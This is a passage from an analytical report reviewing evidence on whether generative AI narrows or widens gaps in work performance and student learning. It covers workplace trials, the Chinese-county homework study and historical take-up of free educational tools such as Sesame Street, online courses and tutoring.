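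Benzell and Myers measure inequality mainly by the difference in output, which is why they conclude that inequality falls and then rises. In this example, however, the ratio of outputs drops from 3 to 1.5 and stays there however good the AI becomes. If an employer paid in proportion to output, relative pay differences would therefore fall and stay lower, even while the difference in dollars grew.

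In the table, the same person is better at both tasks, so the skills are positively correlated. The results change if each worker is better at a different task. Suppose one worker has a skill of 9 in drafting and 4 in choosing, and produces 6, while a colleague has 1 in drafting and 9 in choosing, and produces 3. A drafting AI with a skill of 4 lifts the colleague to 6 and closes the gap. At a skill of 16, it lifts the colleague to 12 and the first worker only to 8, so the colleague is now ahead by 4. An AI with a skill of 16 in choosing that can't draft lifts the first worker to 12 and the colleague only to 4, which widens the original gap from 3 to 8. If that AI then learns to draft equally well, both workers produce 16 and the gap disappears.

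Mental skills seem to be positively correlated in most cases. Among 1,618 Americans in a national survey, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between math and verbal scores on the SAT, the college admission test, and it was positive in every industry and occupation they examined. When skills are positively correlated and the AI is better than the weakest workers but worse than the best, it should narrow performance gaps. Of the ten experiments they list, seven found that gaps narrowed and three found that they widened. But if a company hires only people of similar overall ability, those who are worse at one task will tend to be better at the other, so a trial in one workplace may be a poor guide to the effect on a whole population.

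The model leaves out the Kenyan owners' problem by assuming that workers always know whether the AI is better than they are, so AI never makes anyone worse off. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and that using AI well may be a separate task with its own skill. If people who are good at a job are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, there will be less compression than the table suggests, and weak workers may even end up worse off.

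### Whether better models remove the need for judgment

The Kenyan and Spanish experiments used AI models from 2023, and much of the harm in Kenya might not recur with current ones. In the earlier example, even the worst chooser would lose nothing if the two harmful suggestions disappeared. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a 2026 article for managers, Otis and colleagues propose that a model with access to a firm's accounts could also discard advice that didn't fit. In Benzell and Myers' terms, the AI would then do some of the choosing as well as the drafting, and a gap caused by differences in how well people choose would narrow.

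Users would still have to exercise some judgment. An adviser can only work with the facts it has, so the user has to notice a problem, describe it and decide what a good result would be. A better model might have asked the milk seller about suppliers before it recommended cheese, but the seller would still have had to find the answer. Errors may also become harder to catch as they become rarer and more plausible, because people have less reason to look for them.

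Designers can take over some of this work. Anand and Idan gave some of the beginners who used ChatGPT a roadmap of which topics to study and in what order. These beginners averaged 45% on the exam, against 38% for those who used ChatGPT without the roadmap, and their scores varied less, with an SD of 14 percentage points against 22. The roadmap seemed to help most where skill with ChatGPT was lowest. The differences were only weakly significant, but an extra hour of study a day made no difference, which suggests that these students lacked direction more than time. An AI tutor that sets the questions and selects what comes next therefore requires less judgment from a pupil than an open chatbot does, even if both run on the same model.

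### A test for a new task

Three questions help predict who will gain when AI helps with an unfamiliar task. The first is whether people can use the output as it stands. If they can, their own skill hardly affects the result, and the least skilled should gain most. But output can look finished without being usable, as it did for the consultants who followed GPT-4 to the wrong recommendation.

When AI advice needs filtering or adapting, who gains depends partly on who can tell good advice from bad. The weakest users are better at this in some jobs than in others. A new support agent can probably recognize a sensible reply, but a new business owner may have no idea which of five strategies suits their shop.

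Finally, who gains depends on how much harm an error does and how soon the user notices it. People can experiment when mistakes are minor and easy to see, and the support agents seem to have learned partly from how customers reacted. When mistakes are serious or slow to appear, weak users can end up worse off than they would be without the tool.

AI should help weak writers most with job cover letters, because a letter needs little editing, most applicants can recognize a decent one, and a clumsy sentence does little harm. But when students choose a college and decide how much to borrow, AI advice could well help better-informed families more, unless a counselor or someone else who knows the subject checks the plan. The right answer depends on details that a student may not think to mention, a student whose parents never went to college may find it harder to spot bad advice, and the harm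 from a mistake may take years to appear.

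## What people can still do when the AI is taken away

When AI closes a gap between strong and weak performers, the gap may reopen once they work without it. People may even end up worse off than if they had never used AI, because it did the work they would have learned from. This is the loss through outsourcing, c in the earlier accounting. The size of this loss, and whether weaker or stronger performers lose more, seem to depend mostly on whether the AI replaces their effort or adds to it.

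### The education gap after the task

For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 Argentine adults to reply to an email from an imaginary boss. They had to read a short report on a business, such as a cafeteria, work out what was going wrong, and propose a solution. About half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Right afterwards, everyone answered three questions without AI. For one, they had to name the root cause of the problem. The other two tested whether they had understood a chart and remembered a fact.

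The table shows how far the more educated participants were ahead, in standard deviations:

| | Group without AI | Group given AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task | 0.548 | 0.139 |
| Follow-up questions, with no AI for anyone | 0.300 | 0.200 |

On the follow-up test, the gap between more and less educated participants was 0.200 SD among those who had used AI and 0.300 SD among those who had not. AI therefore narrowed the gap by a third, compared with three quarters on the task itself. Even the third is uncertain, since a difference of 0.100 SD could easily arise by chance in a sample of this size. The rise from 0.139 SD on the task with AI to 0.200 SD on the follow-up doesn't show that the gap began to reopen, because the follow-up was a different test on which the gap was smaller even without AI. Less educated participants scored 0.171 SD higher on the follow-up if they had used AI, which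 is statistically significant, and more educated participants scored 0.071 SD higher, which is not. As with the support agents who stayed fast during outages, there is no sign of harm on average.

But the follow-up was a lenient test of retained skill. It came minutes after the task and concerned the same problem, so anyone who had read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it. All of the gain came from the question about the root cause. Cruces and colleagues therefore call the gain "carry over" rather than "learning". Testing whether people had become better at diagnosing business problems would have required a new problem.

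Effort seems to have mattered more than education. Heavy AI use went with much better follow-up answers only among people who also engaged with the task, which the researchers measured by time spent. Compared with people who had used little help and little time, heavy users who took longer scored 0.73 SD higher, while those who rushed scored only 0.07 SD higher. People who worked for a long time with little AI help also did well, so the time may have mattered more than the AI. But nobody assigned participants to work slowly, and those who did may have been more conscientious.

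The two education groups delegated at similar rates. Among participants with AI, 21% of the less educated and 24% of the more educated used it heavily and rushed. An earlier version of the paper found that less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in the AI's text whole, but they still gained on the follow-up.

### Explanations and finished answers

Students who delegate an exercise lose more than employees who delegate a report, because an exercise is useful only for what students learn by doing it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in Turkish high school math classes, where some students practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot and others with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved more practice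 problems but then scored 0.19 SD lower on an exam without it. These students seem to have relied on the chatbot for solutions without learning the concepts well enough, and the version with hints reduced the harm, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*.

Adults can also learn less when they use AI to pick up a new skill. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which people learned new programming skills with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test and saved no meaningful amount of time. People who copied answers did worse, but those who used the AI to understand the tasks did not show the same decline.

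Contractor and Reyes found the opposite average effect. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury, an American college, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use any AI tool, such as ChatGPT, and about two thirds of that half did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the group with access scored 0.27 SD higher than the other group. The advantage was again 0.27 SD on a second test a week later, when both groups had forgotten some of the material. The second test is better evidence because students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules on the first, which could explain up to a third of their advantage on it.

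The effects differed between students who mostly asked the AI to explain things and those who mostly had it do the work. These are the gains of each over students without AI, in SD:

| | Used AI to explain | Had AI do the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essay quality, with AI | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Essay quality a week later, without AI | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Test on the day | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Test a week later | 0.29 | 0.19 |

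The second group appeared to benefit most in the first essays, but its advantage in writing had disappeared a week later. The evidence that explanations led to lasting gains is weaker than it looks in the table, because the students chose how to use the AI and most of the estimates for the second week are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The weakest students gained least. The bottom quarter by college grades gained 0.05 SD on the first test, while the other three quarters gained between 0.19 and 0.29 SD. The pattern was similar when students were ranked by SAT score, with the bottom quarter gaining 0.06 SD and the third quarter gaining the most, at 0.40 SD. Contractor and Reyes conclude that AI access may widen gaps. But each quarter had only about 50 students, and the average SAT score was 1386, so even the weaker students at Middlebury were strong by national standards.

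Averaging these experiments would be a mistake, because the result depends on how many of each kind researchers happened to run. Contractor and Reyes set their result beside 22 other estimates, and the overall average is a gain of 0.18 SD. The individual results include the loss of 0.19 SD in Turkey and a gain of 0.34 SD from a tutor built around a course textbook, so the average doesn't describe the effect of either kind of tool. Poor studies make the problem worse. In *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, Riley (2026) notes that one prominent meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of others, reported massive learning gains from AI and attracted 400,000 views before it was retracted. Riley also cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, of which only 20 offered credible evidence about cause and effect.

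The Middlebury experiment also fixed how long students worked, which they normally decide for themselves. They had 35 minutes and little else to do, so those with AI worked for as long as the others but spent less of the time writing and more of it reading. Contractor and Reyes caution that their result is therefore about learning per unit of time. Outside a laboratory, students often use AI to finish sooner.

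### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied pupils who were free to do that. They obtained school records for 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China, about 90% of those enrolled. The records cover up to 30 months and include monthly closed-book exams, weekly homework marks, and the times when pupils opened and submitted each assignment online. In June 2025, the local education bureau asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. About 80% were using it by then, up from almost none in 2022. Most used general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

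Nobody assigned pupils to use AI, so the researchers used differences in when pupils started. They compared each user's change in scores since the month before first use with the change over the same period among pupils who never used AI. If a pupil's score falls from 100 before starting to 82 seven months later, while similar pupils who never start go from 100 to 102, the estimated effect is −18 − 2 = −20 points. The method assumes that users' and non-users' scores would have moved in parallel if nobody had used AI, even if the two groups' scores differed at the outset.

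After about six months of use, homework marks were 18% higher and monthly exam scores were 20% lower, both relative to the average for pupils not using AI. The time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. The exam figure is the net effect of everything pupils did with AI, so it includes any gains from AI tutoring as well as the loss from outsourcing.

Pupils without AI almost always needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, so Strömberg and colleagues count an AI user who took less time as having outsourced the work to the AI. By that definition, 58% of AI users outsourced their homework, as did 81% of those who had used AI for more than five months. The fast finishers typically got about the same homework marks as chatbots get on similar questions, and did very badly on exams. Homework marks became misleading as a result, because among AI users with above-average homework marks,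 those with higher marks did worse on exams.

China's two entrance exams matter far more to a pupil's future than the monthly ones. The Zhongkao sorts pupils into high schools of differing quality and vocational schools, and the Gaokao alone determines college admission. Among all AI users who took them in June 2025, the estimated loss was about 7% on each exam. Among those who had started using AI at least two years earlier, it was 24% on the Zhongkao and 18% on the Gaokao. These larger figures cover only the long-term users, but Riley presents them as a fall in overall student performance. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the county's average score on the monthly exams by 9.9% by June 2025. The average loss was smaller because many pupils had started recently and some had not started at all.

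### Whether the loss can be this large

The start dates come from pupils' memories. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each app, but nobody checked whether they did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if the reported dates were too late, scores would have begun to fall before them, and they didn't. They add that if the dates were too early, the loss would appear to build up more slowly but would end up just as large. Neither argument addresses the possibility that a pupil whose marks collapsed in the spring later remembers the AI habit as starting then.

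Something else could have caused both the AI use and the falling marks. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of a child who might start using AI and do worse at school after their parents leave home to find work. But if shocks of this size were common, they would also have affected pupils who didn't use AI, and only five of those pupils ever had their scores drop by 20% or more in six months. The World Bank concludes that such shocks probably explain a very small part of the loss. The same evidence limits how much of the loss faulty memory could explain.

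Strömberg and colleagues also considered whether teachers had changed the exams as more pupils used AI. On exams that were identical across the county's schools, the loss was about 23%. Pupils without AI did no worse in classes where more of their classmates used it, so the comparison group seems to have been unaffected. The loss rose with use, from 5% for pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% for those who used it for five hours or more.

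The size of the effect is harder to accept than its direction, because monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD and Kraft calls a gain of 0.20 SD large. The figure is so high partly because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each pupil's scores over seven to nine subjects. These averages differ less between pupils than scores in one subject do, since a pupil who is weak in history may be good at physics. If the averages have an SD of 14 points and single-subject scores have an SD of 28, a 20-point fall is 1.4 SD on the first scale and 0.7 SD on the second. Most education research uses the single-subject scale, and Strömberg and colleagues say their effects are about half as large on it. The loss in math alone is 0.84 SD.

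That is still very large. Strömberg and colleagues point out that the Turkish students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot also scored 17% lower, close to the 20% drop in their own study. But percentages are a poor way to compare different tests. In standard deviations, the Turkish loss was 0.19, less than a quarter of the Chinese loss in math, so the similar percentages are weak support for their finding.

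A rough check suggests that the estimate for the entrance exams may be too high. For pupils with two years of AI use, the estimated losses are 1.3 to 1.5 SD, or perhaps 0.7 SD on the single-subject scale. By Kraft's benchmark, American pupils improve by 0.40 SD or less in a year, so two years of progress is at most 0.8 SD. Even the smaller figure would mean that the Chinese pupils learned almost nothing for two years. Yet outsourcing saved them only 2.2 to 2.8 hours in a study week of 42 to 44 hours, most of which they spent in class. Strömberg and colleagues reply that practice teaches more per hour than other kinds of study, that pupils who outsource weekend homework probably outsource other work too, and that those who haven't practiced the old material absorb less of the new. All of this is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The benchmark is also imperfect, because missed work may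 lower scores more on an exam tied closely to the curriculum than on a general American test.

The two-year figures also rest on weaker evidence than the monthly ones. AI use stayed low throughout 2023, so few pupils had used it for two years by June 2025. Pupils sit each entrance exam once, so the researchers could not check whether users' and non-users' scores had been moving in parallel before the users took up AI. However, future users and non-users had scored the same on the 2022 Zhongkao, before chatbots were available, and scores suffered most in the same subjects on both kinds of exam.

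Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, adds that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. The study also covers only one county, with 50 to 60 pupils in a class. Even there, the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers adapted. I trust the direction of the effect, since it fits the Turkish experiment, which did assign AI at random. I am much less confident that the 20% figure applies to other places or later years.

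### Pupils who kept working

About one in five AI users kept spending as much time on homework as other pupils. Those who took 50 to 65 minutes per assignment did about as well on exams as pupils without AI who took equally long, and got higher homework marks. Their exam scores had been about average before they used AI, so they were not just the best pupils. Henkel suggests that they used AI to help with the work rather than to avoid it. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that AI reduces the time most pupils spend learning but not how much they learn in a given time.

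AI mainly saves time on homework, so comparing pupils who spent the same time leaves out most of the harm. This comparison therefore doesn't show that AI is harmless if used well. A television in the bedroom might also look harmless if researchers compared only children who slept for eight hours. Very long homework sessions also disappeared, and after six months of using AI, no pupil averaged more than 65 minutes.

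The pupils who kept working did not learn more than pupils without AI either. Their homework marks rose but their exam scores did not, so the county's results provide no evidence that chatbots were useful tutors even for them.

Why some pupils kept working while others outsourced to AI matters for inequality. Strömberg and colleagues list four possible reasons: stronger motivation, closer monitoring by parents, better information about the downsides of outsourcing, and more skill in learning with AI. They consider motivation less likely because both groups had similar earlier exam scores, although pupils with the same marks can differ greatly in motivation. Making the other pupils spend longer on homework under supervision might help them if monitoring was the reason, but if skill was the reason, they would spend the extra time using AI badly.

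### Levelling down

Exam scores fell more among the county's strong pupils than among its weak ones. Strömberg and colleagues divided 8,466 pupils in grades 9 and 12 into thirds by their September 2022 exam scores. After six to ten months of AI use, monthly exam scores had fallen by 24% in the top third and 16% in the bottom third. Entrance exam scores fell by 18% and 11%, respectively.

Both percentages are relative to the average score of all pupils not using AI, so they can be read as points on a scale where that average is 100. The SD on this scale is about 14 points, since a fall of 20 equals 1.4 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the groups would have started at about 116 and 84:

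| | Before AI | With AI | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top third | 116 | 92 | 24 |
| Bottom third | 84 | 68 | 16 |
| Gap | 32 | 24 | 8 |

The gap in points shrinks by a quarter, but this is levelling down: both groups score lower, and a typical pupil from the top third now scores below the average for pupils without AI. In the workplace experiments, the gap narrowed mostly because weaker workers improved. Measured as a ratio, the gap between pupils barely changes, because each group loses about a fifth of its own starting score. Points are the more sensible measure for a test, for the reasons given earlier, but the result is less clear-cut than the comparison of 24% with 16% suggests.

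Strong pupils may lose more because they had been getting more out of their homework. A pupil who used to work through every problem loses more by pasting in answers than one who used to guess or copy from a friend. If stronger students get more out of studying, that would also fit the result at Middlebury, where AI added to students' study instead of replacing it and the weakest students gained least. This is only a guess, and it doesn't fit the Argentine adults well, since the less educated among them gained at least as much on the follow-up.

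The compression also applies only to pupils who use AI. When one of two equally good pupils starts using AI and the other doesn't, a new gap opens between them. If the loss is as large as estimated, this gap averages about 20 points, more than the distance between an average pupil and a typical one in the top third.

This evidence doesn't settle how AI affects the gap by family income. In the invented example near the start of the report, disadvantaged pupils lost twice as much through outsourcing as advantaged ones. If "disadvantaged" means low-scoring, the Chinese evidence suggests the opposite. Strömberg and colleagues compare losses by school level, hours of use, sex and earlier exam scores, but not by family income. They do report which income groups started using AI. Pupils from families with monthly incomes of 5,000 to 10,000 yuan were 11 percentage points more likely to use it than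 those from families with less than 200 yuan. Pupils from families with more than 30,000 yuan were only 7 points more likely to use it than that poorest group. Lower use therefore somewhat protected the poorest pupils, but among the other groups, use did not rise steadily with income.

What happens after pupils start using AI could matter more. Entrance exams rank pupils against one another, so if everyone lost the same number of points, the same pupils would still get the best places. But if pupils who outsource their homework to AI lose more points, some of their places will go to pupils who don't. A parent who is home on the weekend can notice that an hour's homework took 25 minutes, but one who works in a distant city may see only that marks have gone up. If richer families supervise homework more closely, outsourcing could widen the gap between rich and poor pupils even while it narrows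 the gap between pupils who started with high and low scores.

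## Who uses instruction that is free to all

About 80% of the pupils in the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied took up AI without any adult arranging it. Such wide take-up is unusual, because much of the free instruction that broadcasters, universities and governments have offered since the 1960s has gone unused. The people who did use it often had more schooling or better grades to begin with. Differences in take-up (u in the earlier accounting) can therefore widen a gap even when an hour of use helps everyone equally.

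### Television and free courses

In 1970, Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien of the University of Minnesota proposed the knowledge-gap hypothesis. It holds that when the mass media carry more information about a subject, people of higher social status absorb it faster, so the gap in knowledge grows even if everyone learns something. One of their examples came from polls between 1949 and 1965, in which the belief that people would someday reach the moon spread much faster among the college-educated than among those who had left school early. Better-educated people read more easily, already knew more and had friends who talked about such subjects, and newspapers wrote with them in mind. The three researchers thought television might be more equal, because people with little schooling watched it as much as anyone.

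*Sesame Street*, which began in November 1969, taught letters and numbers to preschool children and was aimed especially at those from poor families. Its evaluators, from the Educational Testing Service, planned to compare children they had encouraged to watch with children they had not. But so many of the second group watched anyway that the evaluators grouped the children by how much they watched instead. The heaviest viewers gained the most, and poor children who watched a lot overtook better-off children who watched little.

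Thomas Cook and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 1975 and were much less impressed. Parents who have a child watch an educational program may also teach the child more in other ways, so comparing heavy and light viewers can overstate the program's effect. The children who were encouraged to watch had also received regular visits from the researchers, and the visits themselves could have helped. Because better-off children seemed to watch more, Cook and colleagues thought the program was probably widening the gap. They and the evaluators were partly answering different questions. The evaluators had shown what viewing might do for a poor child who watched, but whether poor children as a group caught up also depended on how many of them watched and for how long.

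Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine compared areas with good and poor reception of *Sesame Street*, so that their results would not depend on which families chose to watch. In 1969 about a third of Americans lived where television sets could not pick up the program well, often because the local station used UHF, a band with poor reception. Kearney and Levine reported in 2019 that preschool-age children in areas with good reception were later about 14% less likely to be behind the normal grade for their age. The effect was larger for boys, Black children and children in poorer areas. The evidence on the children's later education and earnings was inconclusive. The study measures the effect of being able to watch, so its averages include children who never did. It suggests that *Sesame Street* narrowed the gap in early schooling, regardless of differences in who watched.

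Families had to do very little to use the program. It came on at a fixed hour, there were few other channels, and a four-year-old could follow it without help. Taking a free university course requires much more. John Hansen and Justin Reich examined 68 online courses that Harvard and MIT offered between 2012 and 2014, with about 164,000 American participants. For each additional $20,000 in a neighborhood's median income, the odds that a resident took part rose by 27%. Among teenagers who registered, those with a college-educated parent had nearly twice the odds of earning a certificate. The courses were free, so price can't explain these differences. Possible explanations include worse internet connections, not having heard of the courses, weaker preparation and less free time, but Hansen and Reich's data don't separate them.

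### What a computer does by itself

Studies of free or newly bought computers come closer to isolating the effect of equipment, and most of them found little or no academic benefit. Jacob Vigdor and Helen Ladd followed North Carolina pupils in the early 2000s, comparing each pupil's test scores before and after the family got a computer. Math and reading scores fell slightly and stayed lower. Scores also fell where high-speed internet arrived. Vigdor and Ladd concluded that giving every pupil a computer and a fast connection would have widened achievement gaps. But families may buy a computer when other things in their lives are changing, so part of the fall could have another cause.

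A Romanian program avoids most of that problem. The government gave low-income families vouchers worth 200 euros towards a home computer. Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches compared families just below the income limit with those just above it, who were otherwise almost identical. Children whose families won a voucher became better at using computers and may have improved on a test of reasoning, but their school grades fell. They used the computers mostly for games. Grades fell less in homes where parents had rules about homework, which suggests that supervision mattered, although parents who set these rules probably differ in other ways too.

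One Laptop per Child, a project launched in 2005 by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT, aimed to give children in poor countries a cheap laptop they could learn from largely on their own. Peru bought hundreds of thousands of them. In a randomized trial in 318 rural primary schools, Julián Cristia and colleagues found that the program raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18. After 15 months, the pupils were no better at math or language, though they did somewhat better on a reasoning test. Santiago Cueto and colleagues later examined ten years of records from 531 schools and found no significant effect on academic performance, completing school or going to university. The pupils had learned to use computers, but their teachers made little use of the laptops in class.

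The laptops held about 200 books and usually had no internet connection, so they were very different from an AI tutor. But a family that already had books and a parent with time to read them would have got more from the same laptop.

### Knowing about help and acting on it

In an experiment with more than 7,500 households in Bangladesh, Beam, Mukherjee and Navarro Sola (2025) separately tested information about educational technology, a package of mobile data, and support from a teacher. Only the information raised achievement, by 0.15 SD in math. Households that received it were no more likely to use the tools it promoted, but they were about 4.6 percentage points more likely to get private tutoring. The gain therefore doesn't seem to come from families with a connection starting to use tools they hadn't known about.

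The extra tutoring can't be the whole explanation either. If only the newly tutored children had gained, each would have had to gain more than 3 SD to raise the average by 0.15 SD. Perhaps the information made parents pay more attention to schoolwork in general. Telling families about a free tool can improve their children's learning without getting anyone to use it, and if families respond by hiring tutors, those with more money can afford more tutoring.

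In spring 2021, Aspire Public Schools, a network of publicly funded, privately run schools in California, gave 7,000 middle and high school students devices and unlimited access to human tutors by text chat at any hour. *The Inequity of Opt-in Educational Resources* (Robinson, Bisht and Loeb, 2025) reports that only 19% ever used the service. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the figure was 12% for students who had failed a class the previous fall, about half the rate for the others. Only 26 of the 7,000 students logged on three or more times a week, the frequency that tutoring researchers recommend.

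With the cost and the device taken care of, Robinson and colleagues could test reminders. They randomly assigned 4,763 students to groups in which the student, the parents, both or neither received messages encouraging use:

| Who received messages | Change in the share using a tutor |
| --- | --- |
| Student only | No detectable effect |
| Parents only | About 6 percentage points higher |
| Student and parents | About 9 percentage points higher |

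Students who had recently failed a class responded most. Messages to both them and their parents raised their use by 14 percentage points, to match that of other students, according to Brookings' *The good and bad of virtual on-demand tutoring*, which two of the researchers wrote. Messages to students alone had no effect, so forgetting was probably not the main obstacle. It seems to have mattered more that an adult at home knew about the tutoring and brought it up. Even so, about three quarters of the students in the most successful group never tried the tutoring.

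Students in that group were also 4 percentage points more likely to pass all their classes. Tutoring alone is unlikely to explain this gain. The messages brought in about 9 more users per 100 students, so nearly half of those new users would have to have passed all their classes because of tutoring, yet most users had no more than four sessions all term. The messages may also have led parents to ask about missing assignments, or part of the difference may be chance. The result is better evidence for involving parents than for drop-in tutoring.

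The trial also provides little evidence on whether take-up differs between rich and poor families, because most Aspire students came from low-income homes. The gap in take-up was between students with better and worse grades.

Other free offers have met the same reluctance. In a Toronto trial, teachers identified struggling pupils, and researchers offered a random group of parents free online tutoring for their children, for about an hour a week at home. *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning* (2026) reports that only 45% of pupils assigned to the program in its first year reached a first session. In *Supporting Student Engagement During Remote Learning*, Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues (2026) found that adding an instructional aide to Chicago's remote summer classes did not raise pupils' use of Khan Academy, a free math practice website. In a separate experiment, however, weekly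 texts made students more likely to pass summer math.

### The 5 percent problem

Low take-up is easy to miss because companies often report results only for pupils who used a product heavily. In Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*, education adviser Laurence Holt lists several studies of math software with impressive effects: 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL. Each figure applies only to pupils who used the program as recommended. In the Khan Academy study, that meant at least 30 minutes a week, and 4.7% of pupils did so.

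If those pupils gained 0.26 SD and the rest gained nothing, the average gain was about 0.01 SD. About 38% of pupils would have had to use the program as recommended for the average to reach 0.10 SD, the median effect Kraft found in randomized trials. The others probably gained a little from shorter use, so the true average was above 0.01 SD but far below 0.26 SD.

Even the gain among heavy users may be exaggerated, since pupils who choose to practice every week are likely to improve anyway. Suppose a program teaches nothing, but five keen pupils in a class of 100 use it as recommended. They improve by 0.25 SD more than their classmates because they also do their homework. A study comparing the two groups would wrongly estimate the program's effect at 0.25 SD. Matching pupils on earlier test scores removes only some of this bias.

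Randomization doesn't remove self-selection if pupils chose to use a service before the trial began. The Hechinger Report describes a trial of UPchieve, a free drop-in tutoring service, that recruited high schoolers who were already logging in. Researchers paid some of them an extra $5 a week to do at least 10 minutes of math tutoring and sent them reminders. The trial can show how payments and reminders affect students motivated enough to find the service on their own, but not what happens when a school offers it to everyone.

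It is less clear that heavy users are always advantaged. In Washington, DC, the pupils who used the math program Zearn most were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas, but the Khan Academy study found no particular pattern. Low use is also not always the pupils' choice, since use of DreamBox depended more on teachers and schools than on pupils' preferences. Some software discourages the pupils who need it most. Holt mentions a program that deducted points for watching an explanatory video, so few of the pupils who were stuck watched one.

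### Who uses AI now

Chatbots spread without much of this encouragement. The share of American students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, according to a survey cited in CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*. In a later survey, reported in Chatterjee's *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (2026), four in five teens used chatbots for these purposes.

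Whether poorer teenagers report using AI more or less than richer ones depends on the survey question. The figures below come from two surveys. The education organization Britebound asked 3,000 American students in grades 7 to 12 about their AI use in late 2025 (*Teens and the AI Future*, 2026). Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 at about the same time (*Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*).

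| Measure | Less advantaged teens | More advantaged teens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rarely or never use AI (Britebound, by parents' education) | 22% | 10–11% |
| Use AI daily (Britebound, by parents' education) | 19% | 33–37% |
| Do all or most schoolwork with a chatbot's help (Pew, by household income) | About 20% | 7% |

Advantaged teens are those with a parent who has at least a four-year degree in the Britebound rows, and those in households earning $75,000 or more in the Pew row. The rows can all be true if teens from advantaged families use AI more often and for more purposes, while a larger minority of poorer teens rely on it for nearly everything they hand in.

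The surveys do conflict on gender and race. Britebound finds that 21% of girls and 12% of boys use AI rarely or never, and that White teens use it more often than Black and Hispanic teens. Pew Research Center finds similar use by boys and girls, and more use among Black and Hispanic teens than among White teens. Some of the difference may arise because Britebound asked a broader question, about AI tools in general. Pew's sample is probably more reliable, because Ipsos recruited the teens through parents on a randomly sampled panel, while Britebound filled quotas in an online survey.

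The most recent American evidence suggests that richer families are ahead in using AI. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) draws on surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teens by the research organization RAND. Higher-income parents use AI more themselves and encourage their teens to use it, which Diliberti sees as contributing to an income gap in AI use for schoolwork. In the Chinese county, by contrast, use was highest among middle-income families.

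The best international source is PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, which first included questions about AI in 2025. OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that 14% of students in OECD countries never or almost never used AI for any of the kinds of schoolwork listed, while about a fifth used it almost daily. Non-users tended to come from disadvantaged families and frequent users from advantaged ones.

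Students who used chatbots for particular tasks, such as summarizing a text or drafting an assignment, scored lower in science than those who didn't. Lower-scoring students therefore seem more likely to use AI for these tasks, even though richer students use AI more and score higher on average. Students who used AI "to help me learn" every week scored about as well as non-users from similar backgrounds, while daily and occasional users scored lower. PISA tests students only once, so these figures can't separate the effect of AI on achievement from differences in who chooses to use it.

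AI use also differs widely among countries with similar results. Korea, Singapore, Japan and Estonia all score well, but students in Japan and Estonia use AI less for schoolwork, so a school system can do well without high AI use. The OECD suggests that national policies on digital learning may explain part of the difference.

All three obstacles to using free instruction probably still apply to AI, though none of these surveys separates them. The OECD names devices, connections and paid tools as possible reasons why poorer students use AI less, but doesn't test them. In Britain, Internet Matters found that 98% of parents in households earning £80,000 or more were aware of or knowledgeable about AI, compared with 79% in a lower-income group. RAND's finding on parents who encourage their teens is about adult prompting, which mattered most at Aspire.

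### Paid versions and school access

AI companies usually offer a free version and sell subscriptions with higher limits or stronger models. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month when it launched in 2023. That is $240 a year, which is a lot for a poor family to spend when a child can use a weaker version for free.

A paid subscription may not matter much for homework answers. Strömberg and colleagues cite tests in which two Chinese models from early in the spread of chatbots correctly answered around 90% of a set of school questions, so pupils who want something to copy have had a good enough source for years. A subscription could matter more for instruction, because a child who works on algebra for an hour may run into usage limits, and a stronger model may be better at working out what the child has misunderstood. How much a subscription adds to learning is unknown.

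Schools could remove this difference by paying for everyone. When they do, nearly everyone tries the tool, but they may not use it much. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that when a Tennessee trial put an AI tutor into required math sessions, 96% of students messaged it at least once, but most rarely asked it for help.

School support for AI currently seems to favor students who already have advantages. In Britebound's survey, 55% of private school students used AI daily, compared with 21% of students in traditional public schools. Private school students were also more than four times as likely to say that most of their teachers encouraged it. But the two kinds of school differ in many other ways, including parents' income, so teachers' encouragement may explain little of the difference in use.

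What teachers do with AI may matter more than whether they allow it. About six in ten students in the PISA survey had been asked in class to judge the quality of information from AI, and disadvantaged students were less likely to have been asked. Frequent users of AI for learning who had done such exercises scored slightly higher than other students. But the OECD found no link between the exercises themselves and scores after accounting for family and school background, so this is weak evidence that the exercises help.

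### Whether unprompted use is instruction

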